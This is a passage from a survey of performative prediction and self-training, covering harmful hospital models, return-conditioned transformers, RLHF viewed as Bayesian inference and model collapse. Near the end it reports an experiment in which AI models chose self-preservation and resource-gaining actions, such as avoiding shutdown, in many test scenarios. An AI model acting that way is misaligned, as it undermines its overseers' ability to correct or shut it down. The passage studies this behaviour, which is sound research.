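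| Hospital treats everyone | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hospital follows the model | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

AUC, the usual measure of how well a medical model tells patients apart, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. Deploying a model can lead to ten more deaths per hundred patients and still raise its AUC. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies under which the model's AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment.

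A calibration check would catch the problem at first, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients whose survival rate is now only 30%. The standard advice is to update a model that has drifted. Retraining changes the prediction to 30%, but the hospital still withholds the treatment under its rule. The model is now accurate, calibrated and performatively stable, and its log loss is 0.61, down from 0.65 before the hospital used it.

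The reverse can also happen. If doctors give an effective drug to the patients with the highest predicted risk, those patients do better, the gap between them and everyone else narrows, and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both on historical records and after deployment, using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore lose calibration when a hospital starts using it. Their proofs cover a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one.

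Testing a model on the patients it has already affected can also mislead a developer about the wider population. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study what a developer can infer about a population from a sample when both react to the predictions. In their worst case, the sample makes the predictions come true while the population does the opposite. Their bounds, which they illustrate with data on prediction-informed assignments to job training, imply that the more a model changes the world, the less a developer can learn from the result. They also find that retraining on the distorted sample can improve the guarantees.

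In the cancer example, the developers fitted the model to old records without rewarding it for deaths, and the harm came from the hospital's rule for using it. To detect such cases, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomized trials that give only some caregivers access to the model and compare patient outcomes. For building models, they recommend predicting survival under each treatment, P(survival | do(treatment)), instead of survival under past practice. The trials protect patients better than any accuracy check, but a hospital that ran many of them and kept the model with the best outcomes would also be selecting predictors by their consequences, this time deliberately.

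## Predictors used as policies, and policies trained as posteriors, since 2021

The hospital in the cancer example needed its own rule to turn survival predictions into treatment decisions. A developer can avoid needing such a rule by using a predictor to infer which action came before a good result, then taking that action. Researchers had already built policies this way for systems that learn by trial and error, and in 2021 they extended the approach to transformers trained on fixed records. Conversely, other researchers have shown that several common forms of reward training approximate a posterior.

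### Asking for a high score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned a sequence predictor into a player of video games and a controller of simulated robots. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a fixed set of recorded episodes, good and bad. At each step, compute the return-to-go, which is the total reward from there to the end.
2. Write each episode as a sequence of return-to-go, situation and action, repeated for every step.
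3. Train a transformer to predict each recorded action from what comes before it, using log loss when the actions are discrete.
4. To use the model, write the desired score where the first return-to-go would be, and carry out the action it predicts.
5. Subtract the reward received from the desired score, and repeat until the episode ends.

The first three steps are behavioral cloning with an extra input, and the goal comes in only at step 4.

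Each record in the earlier archive of 500 warnings and 500 "safe" announcements in world A can be labeled with a return of 1 for no run and 0 for a run. A model trained on these records and conditioned on a return of 1 would warn 36% of the time, like the clone of the filtered records. Someone who wanted runs could condition the same model on a return of 0, and it would warn 83% of the time. Its parameters encode no preference between the outcomes, so the preference has to come from the query.

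This can produce behavior better than anything in the records. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks through a graph, where the walker loses a point for each step until it reaches the goal. At each node, they had the model generate the highest return it could and then a matching action. It found shortest paths that none of the training walks had taken.

Decision Transformer trained on 1% of another system's recorded play on four Atari games, with scores scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer. It scored 267 on Breakout, compared with 139 for the same network without the return input. On Qbert it scored 15, while Conservative Q-Learning, a leading offline reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 104. Over nine datasets of simulated robots learning to run and hop, the averages were 74.7 for Decision Transformer, 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning and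 46.4 for plain cloning. Some of this gain resembles the effect of deleting the bad records and cloning the rest, since cloning the best 10% of the recorded steps often did about as well when data were plentiful.

*RvS* (2021) puts many such methods into one framework, in which the model conditions on either a goal to reach or an average future reward, so the requested outcome doesn't have to be a score. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this conditioning to safety, where a developer can request values for several returns at once.

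### When the high score was luck

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, asked what policy this training produces with unlimited data. By Bayes' rule, it is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β is the policy that produced the records, s the situation, a the action and g the requested return. The old policy serves as the prior, and actions that often preceded g gain weight.

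They prove that this works if the records contain the requested return often enough, chance plays little part, and the request falls by each reward received. The policy then falls short of the requested return by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

where ε limits the probability that chance alters a step, α is the share of records with the requested return and H is the number of steps. With 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and ε of 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points if a tenth of the records have the requested return. If only one in a hundred do, the bound is 10.2, more than the highest possible score, so it guarantees nothing.

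Chance can lead a model to choose badly when it is asked for a particular payoff. Option A always pays 1, while option B pays 3 a quarter of the time and averages 0.75. Only B ever paid 3, so a model asked for 3 always picks B. Asking for 1 would fix this, but in another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples no request works. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an old supervisor warned 100 of 1,000 shaky banks, and 90 of those survived. Of the 900 that got no warning, 90 survived by luck. Half of the 180 survivors had been warned, so a model asked for survival warns half the time, and half the banks survive. If it warned every bank, 90% would survive.

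Return-conditioned training can fail even when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe such a task, where the policy that produced the records usually played badly after the better opening move. A total of 3 points therefore appears in the records about 16 times as often after the worse opening (calculated from their formulas). Only totals above half the number of steps indicate the better opening, and with 20 steps fewer than one episode in ten billion has such a total. Dynamic programming values individual steps and chains the values together, so each step only has to appear somewhere in the records. It can also join the good first half of one episode to the good second half of another, which researchers call stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that return-conditioned training can't do this in general, and a chapter of *Deep Reinforcement Learning*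 (2026) still lists the inability to stitch as the central limitation of Decision Transformers.

A developer can avoid the luck problem by using the predictor only to estimate what would follow each possible action and leaving the choice to something else. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) defines a world model for language-model agents as a predictor of the next observation, given the current state and an action that the agent hasn't carried out. In *Social World Models* (2025), one language model drafts an action, another predicts how people might interpret it and how the environment might respond, and the first then revises the draft. In such a system, Option B would keep its true 25% chance of winning, because the prediction is conditioned on an action instead of a hoped-for result. The preference for some results over others is in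 the model that drafts and revises. But this works only if the predictor estimates what would happen under do(action), and a model trained on records of other people's actions may estimate something else.

### A model's own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, and then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, when the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, because the model uses its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

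The same mistake grows over several steps. Suppose half the banks are weak. An expert who has read a bank's inspection report warns about 90% of weak banks and 10% of sound ones each month. A model learns from the warnings but never sees the reports. On a new bank it happens to issue a warning, and there are two ways to update:

P(weak | warning) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

P(weak | do(warning)) = 0.5

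The model issued the warning without any information, so the probability of weakness should stay at 0.5. It would be 0.9 if the expert had issued the warning. A model that uses 0.9 anyway will warn again next month with probability 0.82, and after two warnings it will put the probability of weakness at 0.99.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and everything else as observations, so that the model learns only from the effects of its actions. Suppose a weak bank has a 0.4 chance of a run and a sound one 0.1, regardless of any announcement. If no run follows the model's first warning, the corrected probability that the bank is weak falls to 0.40. Without the correction, it is 0.86.

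Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot-machine problem with five levers, where an expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time. Of the three models that treated their own pulls as evidence, two settled mostly on a wrong lever. The other three models treated their pulls as interventions, and all of them tried several levers and ended on the best one. These short simulations are only an illustration, but Ortega and colleagues note that treating pulls as interventions amounts to Thompson sampling and converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

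They also point out that conditioning on a desired goal has the same flaw. In the bank example, asking the model what the expert did "given no run" lowers the model's probability that the bank is weak from 0.5 to 0.4 before anything has happened. The model therefore warns 42% of the time instead of 50%.

The flaw sometimes does little harm. If the model could read the inspection reports, for example, the expert's choice would reveal nothing extra, and both calculations would agree. Otherwise, the correction requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert. In Ortega and colleagues' training method, the model acts while an expert who knows those facts states the right action. The model is scored on the probability it gave to the expert's action and gets no reward for its own. The method resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. Ortega and colleagues write that, without assumptions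 about the hidden facts, recorded demonstrations alone are not enough, however many there are.

Language models face the same problem because they learn from text by people who knew things the text doesn't mention. A sentence the model generates enters its context in the same form as one written by a person, and the model predicts the next words as if an informed writer had written it.

Discarding the evidence in one's own choice can also be a mistake. Suppose two supervisors use copies of the same deterministic program on the same bank file. If one copy announces "at risk", the other will too, so the first announcement is good evidence about the second. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory for agents in this sort of position. It extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with a Bayesian prior over computable environments, by making the agent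 part of the universe it predicts, so that its predictions cover its own behavior as well as everyone else's. The agent's prior favors universes with short descriptions, and a universe full of similar agents has a shorter description than one full of different agents. The paper proves that such agents remain consistent when they predict one another. Because the theory describes agents throughout, even a posterior that includes one's own actions is compatible with pursuing goals.

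### What reward training does to prediction

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured how turning a language model into an assistant affects its predictions. They compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to get high scores from the reward model.

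On nine collections of text, the RLHF versions consistently predicted the next word less well than the models they came from, even on chat data similar to what they had trained on. The gap remained after Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on each collection.

But the RLHF models were very good at predicting their own writing. On text they had generated, they gave their top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. When Li and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of the RLHF answers on average. Whole passages recurred in the same order across answers.

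Li and colleagues suggest this happens because a long answer is easier to write well if the writer can foresee how it will continue, so an agent benefits from making its own future text predictable. A predictor of other people's text, however, has to preserve all the uncertainty in that text. They argue that these two aims must conflict to some degree for a model of a given size. In the terms of performative prediction, each sentence a model writes becomes part of the situation it must continue from. RLHF can reward the model for steering toward easy continuations, but log loss on human text does not.

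The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. The study covered a few models from before mid-2024, didn't repeat training with different random seeds, and tested only RLHF. Li and colleagues propose pairing an agent with a separate world model, an approach *Social World Models* later used.

### A language model as the prior

The RLHF recipe includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this penalty turns the reward objective into posterior inference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from what happens without it. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Developers avoid this collapse by maximizing

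E over x ~ π of r(x) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the pretrained model, π the model in training, r(x) the reward for text x and β the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β [ln π*(x) − ln π₀(x) + ln Z]

The KL penalty is β times the average of ln π(x) − ln π₀(x). When one subtracts it from the average reward, the π₀ terms cancel, and the objective becomes

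β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

β ln Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*. It has the form of a posterior, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

Suppose a pretrained model writes a blunt notice about a bank 90% of the time and a tactful one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 2. At β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 7.39, so the best policy writes the tactful notice 45% of the time. It does so 86% of the time at β = 0.5, practically always at β = 0.1, and only 12% of the time at β = 10.

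A developer can reach the same 45% without reward training by generating 1,000 notices from the pretrained model, keeping all 100 tactful ones, and keeping each blunt one with probability exp(−2), which leaves about 122 blunt notices. Korbak and colleagues conclude that defining the target distribution and sampling from it are separate problems, and that reinforcement learning is only one way to do the sampling. They add that reward training degenerates without the penalty, while other methods that minimize a divergence from a target work well and are not reinforcement learning.

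*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the formula to an agent's whole trajectory instead of a single text, for agents that a developer can use only as a black box. When the environment makes the trajectory partly random, though, the policy may be unable to match the posterior, just as no policy could change how often option B pays.

In practice, the penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that training with the penalty often gives much the same result as training without it and stopping early at the same distance from the original model. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain some patterns in RLHF experiments, such as how reward grows with distance from the original model.

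### GFlowNets and the corrected reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object x with probability proportional to a reward R(x). If x is a theory and R(x) is its prior probability times the probability of fixed data under it, the network is trained to sample theories from the Bayesian posterior.

This looks like maximum entropy reinforcement learning, but the two differ when the same object can be built in several ways. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, give the example of three molecules assembled from fragments. One can be assembled in two orders and each of the others in only one. If all three have the same reward, each should appear a third of the time. The maximum entropy policy spreads its probability evenly over the four assembly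 orders, so the molecule with two orders appears half the time.

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed how to correct this. They give a finished object the reward ln R(x), and they add a reward at each earlier step of

ln P_B(s | s′)

where P_B is a fixed probability that the partial object s′ came from s. With an even split, the molecule with two orders gets an extra ln ½ along each of them. Each order then counts half as much, and the total comes out right. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that with these rewards and an entropy weight of 1, the best policy in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning is exactly the GFlowNet's policy. Earlier work had held that the equivalence applied only where each object could be built in a single way.

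The correspondence covers the algorithms too. Tiapkin and colleagues show that trajectory balance, a standard GFlowNet loss, becomes a policy gradient with a baseline when the training data come from the current policy. Deleu and colleagues extend the corrected reward to any temperature and match more pairs of losses. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) notes that these results concern the entropy-regularized objective, not ordinary reward maximization. A GFlowNet should sample each object with probability proportional to its reward, while an ordinary reward maximizer would produce only the best one.

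### What the reward is computed from

These equivalences let a developer train toward an ordinary posterior with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Suppose the records contain one warning, followed by a run. A model names world A or world B, starting from even odds, and its reward is the log of the probability that world assigns to the record, which is ln 0.5 for A and ln 0.02 for B. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the best policy names world A with probability 0.5/0.52, or 0.96, which is the Bayesian posterior. This target does not depend on what depositors do afterward.

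Suppose the algorithm and the penalty stay the same, but the model now chooses between "safe" and "at risk" and gets a reward of 1 if no run follows. The best policy warns 40% of the time in world A and 52% in world B, or 2% and 69% at β = 0.1. The objective is still equivalent to matching a distribution of the form prior × exp(reward/β), but that distribution now depends on how depositors respond.

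Calling a method reinforcement learning, supervised learning or Bayesian inference therefore doesn't settle whether its target is consequence-independent. The target is independent of what happens next if the reward is computed from the output and fixed data, but not if the reward depends on the world's response. The columns of the earlier two-by-two table separate these two cases.

A fixed target can still favor outputs for their expected effects, as it did with the low-temperature planner that output "safe" almost every time. Tiapkin and colleagues' molecule experiments used a frozen model to predict how well a molecule binds to a protein, so nobody had to make the molecule and no result could change the reward. An RLHF reward model trained on old comparisons also stays fixed during training, but it estimates people's reactions. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the risk of implicit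 agency to this kind of training, and their own restriction excludes rewards that induce a preference about future states of the world.

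## Training on a model's own outputs, 2023 to 2026

A training target can also change without any reward, because a model's outputs can end up in the data for its next training run. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where people post what earlier models wrote. They also have models write training text, called synthetic data, and in distillation they train one model to reproduce another's answers. All of this can be ordinary training with log loss, in which no update depends on an output's consequences.

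### How much of the web models have written

According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), about 24% of the web pages that a crawler can reach contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training, and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. It was 11.6% for the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia, and 27.5% for the least connected, which are mostly small businesses, local groups and personal pages. The amount of AI text in a developer's training data therefore depends on which parts of the web she uses.

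Other counts differ widely. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages sampled in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. They used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors. The results probably differ partly because Bestvater, Smith and colleagues reported the raw share of flagged pages, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text that the detectors miss and left out pages with little text. The marketing firm Graphite counted only newly published English articles and found that the AI share has stayed at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

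### A coin predictor that learns from its own draws

Suppose a predictor estimates a coin's chance of landing heads as the share of heads in its data. After two heads and two tails, its forecast is 0.5. It then samples a toss from that forecast, adds the result to its data as if it were a real toss, and recalculates. A head raises the forecast to 0.6 and a tail lowers it to 0.4. Both are equally likely, so the expected forecast is still 0.5.

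The same holds at every later step. With h heads among n records, the forecast is p = h/n, and the expected next forecast is

p × (h + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − p) × h/(n + 1) = (h + p)/(n + 1) = p

The last step uses h = np. But a single run doesn't stay at 0.5. One draw can move the forecast by at most 1/(n + 1), so the steps shrink as records accumulate, and the forecast settles at a value that depends heavily on the first few draws. This process is called a Pólya urn. Over many runs, the final values follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which has density 6x(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. About 30% of runs end within 0.1 of 0.5, while 21% end below 0.2 or above 0.8.

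Beta(2, 2) is also the posterior for the coin's true rate of heads after one head and one tail, starting from a flat prior, which has the same effect as one extra toss of each kind. The run therefore ends at a random draw from the predictor's starting beliefs, but the predictor now treats that value as nearly certain, even though nobody has tossed the coin again.

This process doesn't favor heads over tails, but two copies of the predictor that start from the same four records will end with different forecasts, so the prior and the real data no longer determine the forecast. Each forecast is still the correct posterior prediction for the records in the file, but some of those records are the predictor's own guesses. Checking the forecast against new records generated by the predictor wouldn't reveal the error, because a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.8 produces heads 80% of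 the time. Every forecast is self-consistent here, whereas only certain forecasts were in the earlier bank examples.

More real data limits the damage. The supervisor's model, with a flat prior and 1,000 old bank records, would end up near 0.10 after endless self-training, with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

### What a label does

A head from a real flip is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as probable with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as with one that lands heads 30% of the time, so by Bayes' rule it shifts the odds toward the first coin. A head that the predictor drew from its own forecast of 0.5 had a probability of 0.5 whichever coin is the real one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If every draw is labeled with its origin, the predictor can add a million of its own draws to its data and its posterior will still be Beta(2, 2). Ortega and colleagues' models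 used the same correction when they treated their own lever pulls as interventions.

The ratio is 1 only if the source of the draw contained no information about the coin beyond what the learner already has. Draws from another laboratory's model, trained on a million real tosses, would be good evidence about the coin even if they were labeled as model outputs. Distillation likewise works because the student picks up what the teacher learned from data the student never had. A useful label therefore has to identify the model and its training data, not just mark the text as machine-made.

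The predictor also avoids false certainty if it knows only that half of the new records are its own draws at 0.5. A head then has a probability of 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 with the first coin and 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 with the second, so each head favors the first coin by 1.5 to 1. The predictor learns more slowly than it would from real tosses alone.

In practice, nobody has a reliable way to label web text. *SynthSentry* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of self-training for offering no procedure to tell whether an unlabeled collection of text is contaminated. Labels also can't help when a published forecast causes a bank run, because the record of that bank run is genuine.

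### Model collapse

Research on self-training grew quickly in 2023, when a preprint introduced the term "model collapse" for the way models degrade when they train on the outputs of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published it in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then gave the model each 64-token passage of the training set and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued this way for nine generations.

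The researchers measured perplexity, a form of log loss in which lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text lowered it from 115 to 34, and training on generated text raised it again. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, quality fell only slightly.

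Shumailov and colleagues also worked out where the process ends in simple cases. Suppose the coin predictor discards its old records each round and keeps only four new draws. In the first round, it has a one in eight chance of drawing four identical tosses, after which it can never draw anything else. This eventually happens in every run, and the probability of ending on a given outcome equals that outcome's share of the original data. Again, no outcome gains an advantage on average. But rare outcomes usually vanish first, which matters when they are important to predict, as bank runs are.

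Around the same time, Alemohammad and colleagues tested image generators in three kinds of training loop. The first used only synthetic images, the second added synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones, and the third mixed in fresh real images each round. In a face-generation experiment with the second kind of loop, where synthetic images accumulated over the rounds, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off.

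Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that most of these studies assumed, unrealistically, that new data replaces old data, since old web pages don't disappear when new ones go up. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. Each new model trained either on the previous model's stories alone or on those plus the original collection and all earlier generated stories. Test error rose in the first case. In the second it stayed level or fell, for every model size and sampling temperature they tried. As a control, they replaced the old data with an ever larger set of generated stories. Error still rose, though more slowly, so the amount of data alone didn't explain the difference.

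The result was less clear for images. With generators trained on 200,000 photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the damage but did not stop it, and later generators no longer produced details such as glasses. The "real" stories in the language experiment were also written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment shows only that keeping the original data helps.

### Where π²/6 comes from

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound for linear regression. The argument is easiest to follow with a single average. Suppose the first model estimates an average from one batch of real records, with a random error of variance v. Each model generates a new batch of the same size, whose average is the model's estimate plus a fresh error of variance v.

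If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after n generations the variance is nv. If the batches accumulate, the nth model trains on n of them. The first n − 1 have the average m₍ₙ₋₁₎, which was the previous model's estimate, and the newest has the average m₍ₙ₋₁₎ + eₙ, where eₙ is the fresh error. The new estimate is

mₙ = [(n − 1) m₍ₙ₋₁₎ + m₍ₙ₋₁₎ + eₙ] / n = m₍ₙ₋₁₎ + eₙ/n

Dividing an error by n divides its variance by n², so the total variance is

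v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The table gives the error variance as a multiple of v.

| What each model trains on | After 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch from the previous model | 10 | 100 | none |
| n batches from the previous model | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| All batches so far, real and generated | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |
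| The real batch only, with generated data labeled and ignored | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exact limit depends on the batch size. A model that refits after every draw, as the coin predictor does, ends with about twice the original variance if it started with many records.

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that the same bound holds for a large family of standard statistical models when the datasets are large, even as the real data's share of the total shrinks toward zero. But a model at the bound, 1.645, is still worse than one trained on the original records alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) tries to fix this by weighting the data. Dey and Donoho also note that developers could give synthetic data less weight if they had good tools for recognizing it.

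### Confirmations and limits

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. The doubling and leveling off in the face experiment counts as collapse if any loss of quality does, as Alemohammad and colleagues assumed, but not if error has to grow without limit, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, think the catastrophic scenarios mostly depend on developers throwing away their old data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

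*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter result. In a regression setting, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. This is compatible with the accumulation result's π²/6 bound, which keeps error from growing indefinitely over generations but doesn't guarantee that more data would remove it. For example, if 1% of the supervisor's records come from a faulty model that reports a run rate of 0.30, the pooled rate approaches 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.102, and a billion more records with the same mixture won't bring it back to 0.10. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms the problem for mixed training but finds that a two-stage procedure avoids it.

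*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse when a model re-estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve in every round. The share can even shrink toward zero, if it does so slowly enough, though the estimate of the mean then converges more slowly. This doesn't conflict with the 1% result, because the synthetic data here come from a model that improves along with the estimate, while the faulty model in the bank example never improves.

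The largest test on language models covers only one generation, so it doesn't show what repeated rounds would do. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. Web pages rephrased by a model caused no degradation, and mixing them with twice as much web text let models reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster on large data budgets. Models trained only on textbook chapters that a model had written from keywords and outlines did notably worse than models trained on web text, and a mixture that was two-thirds textbooks also fell short. A plausible explanation is that a rephrased page keeps information from its human author, whereas a textbook written from an outline contains mostly what the model had already learned.

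### Drift with a direction

The coin predictor samples at exactly its forecast probabilities, so its forecast has no preferred direction. Many real systems don't sample this way, because developers often generate text at a low temperature, which makes probable words even more probable. Suppose the bank forecaster gives a run a probability of 0.10, then squares its probabilities and rescales them before drawing, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. It draws a run 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%, of the time. Its forecast falls, the next draws contain even fewer runs, and the forecast heads toward zero. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data in each round, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

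Other biases build up in the same way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a proof about self-distillation, in which a regression model with a built-in pull toward zero trains on its predecessor's predictions. The pull reduces overfitting at first, but every generation applies it again, and eventually all predictions shrink to zero. In Bayesian terms, the learner counts its prior again in every generation instead of only once. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that cutting the process short is enough to cause a growing drift.

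Unlike the urn, these systems favor some outcomes, but the method of sampling or fitting determines which ones, regardless of their consequences. The sharpened forecaster would drift toward "no run" however much or little harm a run would do. If it initially gave a run a probability of 0.9, it would drift toward predicting a run every time.

### Generated data that leaves the target in place

Networks that learn Bayesian inference from simulations avoid these problems, although they train entirely on artificial data. The prior generates the data, so the network's mistakes never enter it, and more simulations bring the network closer to the best forecast. With a flat prior over a coin's bias, for example, the best forecast after one head and one tail is a 0.5 probability of heads, however many coins are simulated.

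The two cases differ in whether changing the learner's parameters would change the generated data. Dey and Donoho make this distinction in their notation, which separates data generated by a fixed, known model from data generated by a learned one. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train only on synthetic data without collapsing, provided the data come from a stable source. But a stable source can still be inaccurate, and a network trained on a bad prior will reproduce the prior's errors.

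A learner can generate its own training examples if the answers come from elsewhere. In DAgger's driving example, the learner drives and an expert supplies the corrections. A GFlowNet samples theories and scores them against fixed records.

### Text about AI

Some training text describes the model itself, or at least systems like it. If the web is full of stories about scheming machines, a language model asked to continue a conversation as an AI assistant might predict scheming. Its prediction is also its behavior, so any forecast of what the assistant will do comes true. As with the coin predictor, accuracy doesn't favor one forecast over another, and the training text strongly influences which one the model makes.

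Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, written by other language models, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

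The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
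|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, and with a prompt that asked for such behavior, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that text about AI influences what models choose, but gives only mixed support to the fear that stories about AI behaving badly produce dangerous systems. Multiple-choice answers from small models are also weak evidence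 of what a capable system does when it can act.

This experiment matters for the question of agency because the models learned to choose or avoid self-preservation by predicting text, and no training step rewarded them for staying switched on. A predictor trained on a fixed target can imitate a character with goals, just as a model trained to copy a careful driver steers around obstacles.

### From drift to selection

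When a model trains on its own outputs, its target is no longer fixed, because it depends on the model's earlier outputs as well as on the prior and the real data. This doesn't by itself make the model favor an output for its effects. The model's outputs influence its successor, but log loss doesn't reward using that influence.

A developer could accidentally add such credit, as she could by choosing among bank forecasters based on realized loss. If she runs many copies of the coin predictor and tests each on its own latest draws, a copy that settled at 0.05 beats one that stayed at 0.5, with a log loss of about 0.20 compared to 0.69. Testing every copy on real tosses would avoid this.

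Choosing which outputs go into the next dataset has a similar effect, as it did when a developer deleted the records that ended in a bank run. If people keep every head but discard one tail in ten, the forecast probability of heads drifts toward 1 whatever the early draws were. User approval can similarly filter a chatbot's answers by their effects.

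## Scoring models by how people and the world respond, 2024 to 2026

A company that runs a chatbot can see how people react to each answer, such as whether they tap a thumbs-up, keep talking or come back the next day. Once a developer trains on those reactions, or uses them to decide which model to keep, some outputs become more common because of their effect on people. The reactions can serve as a reward, as the result of an A/B test (which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product), as the criterion for choosing among saved versions of a model, or as text that the model reads during a conversation.

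### Thumbs-up as a reward

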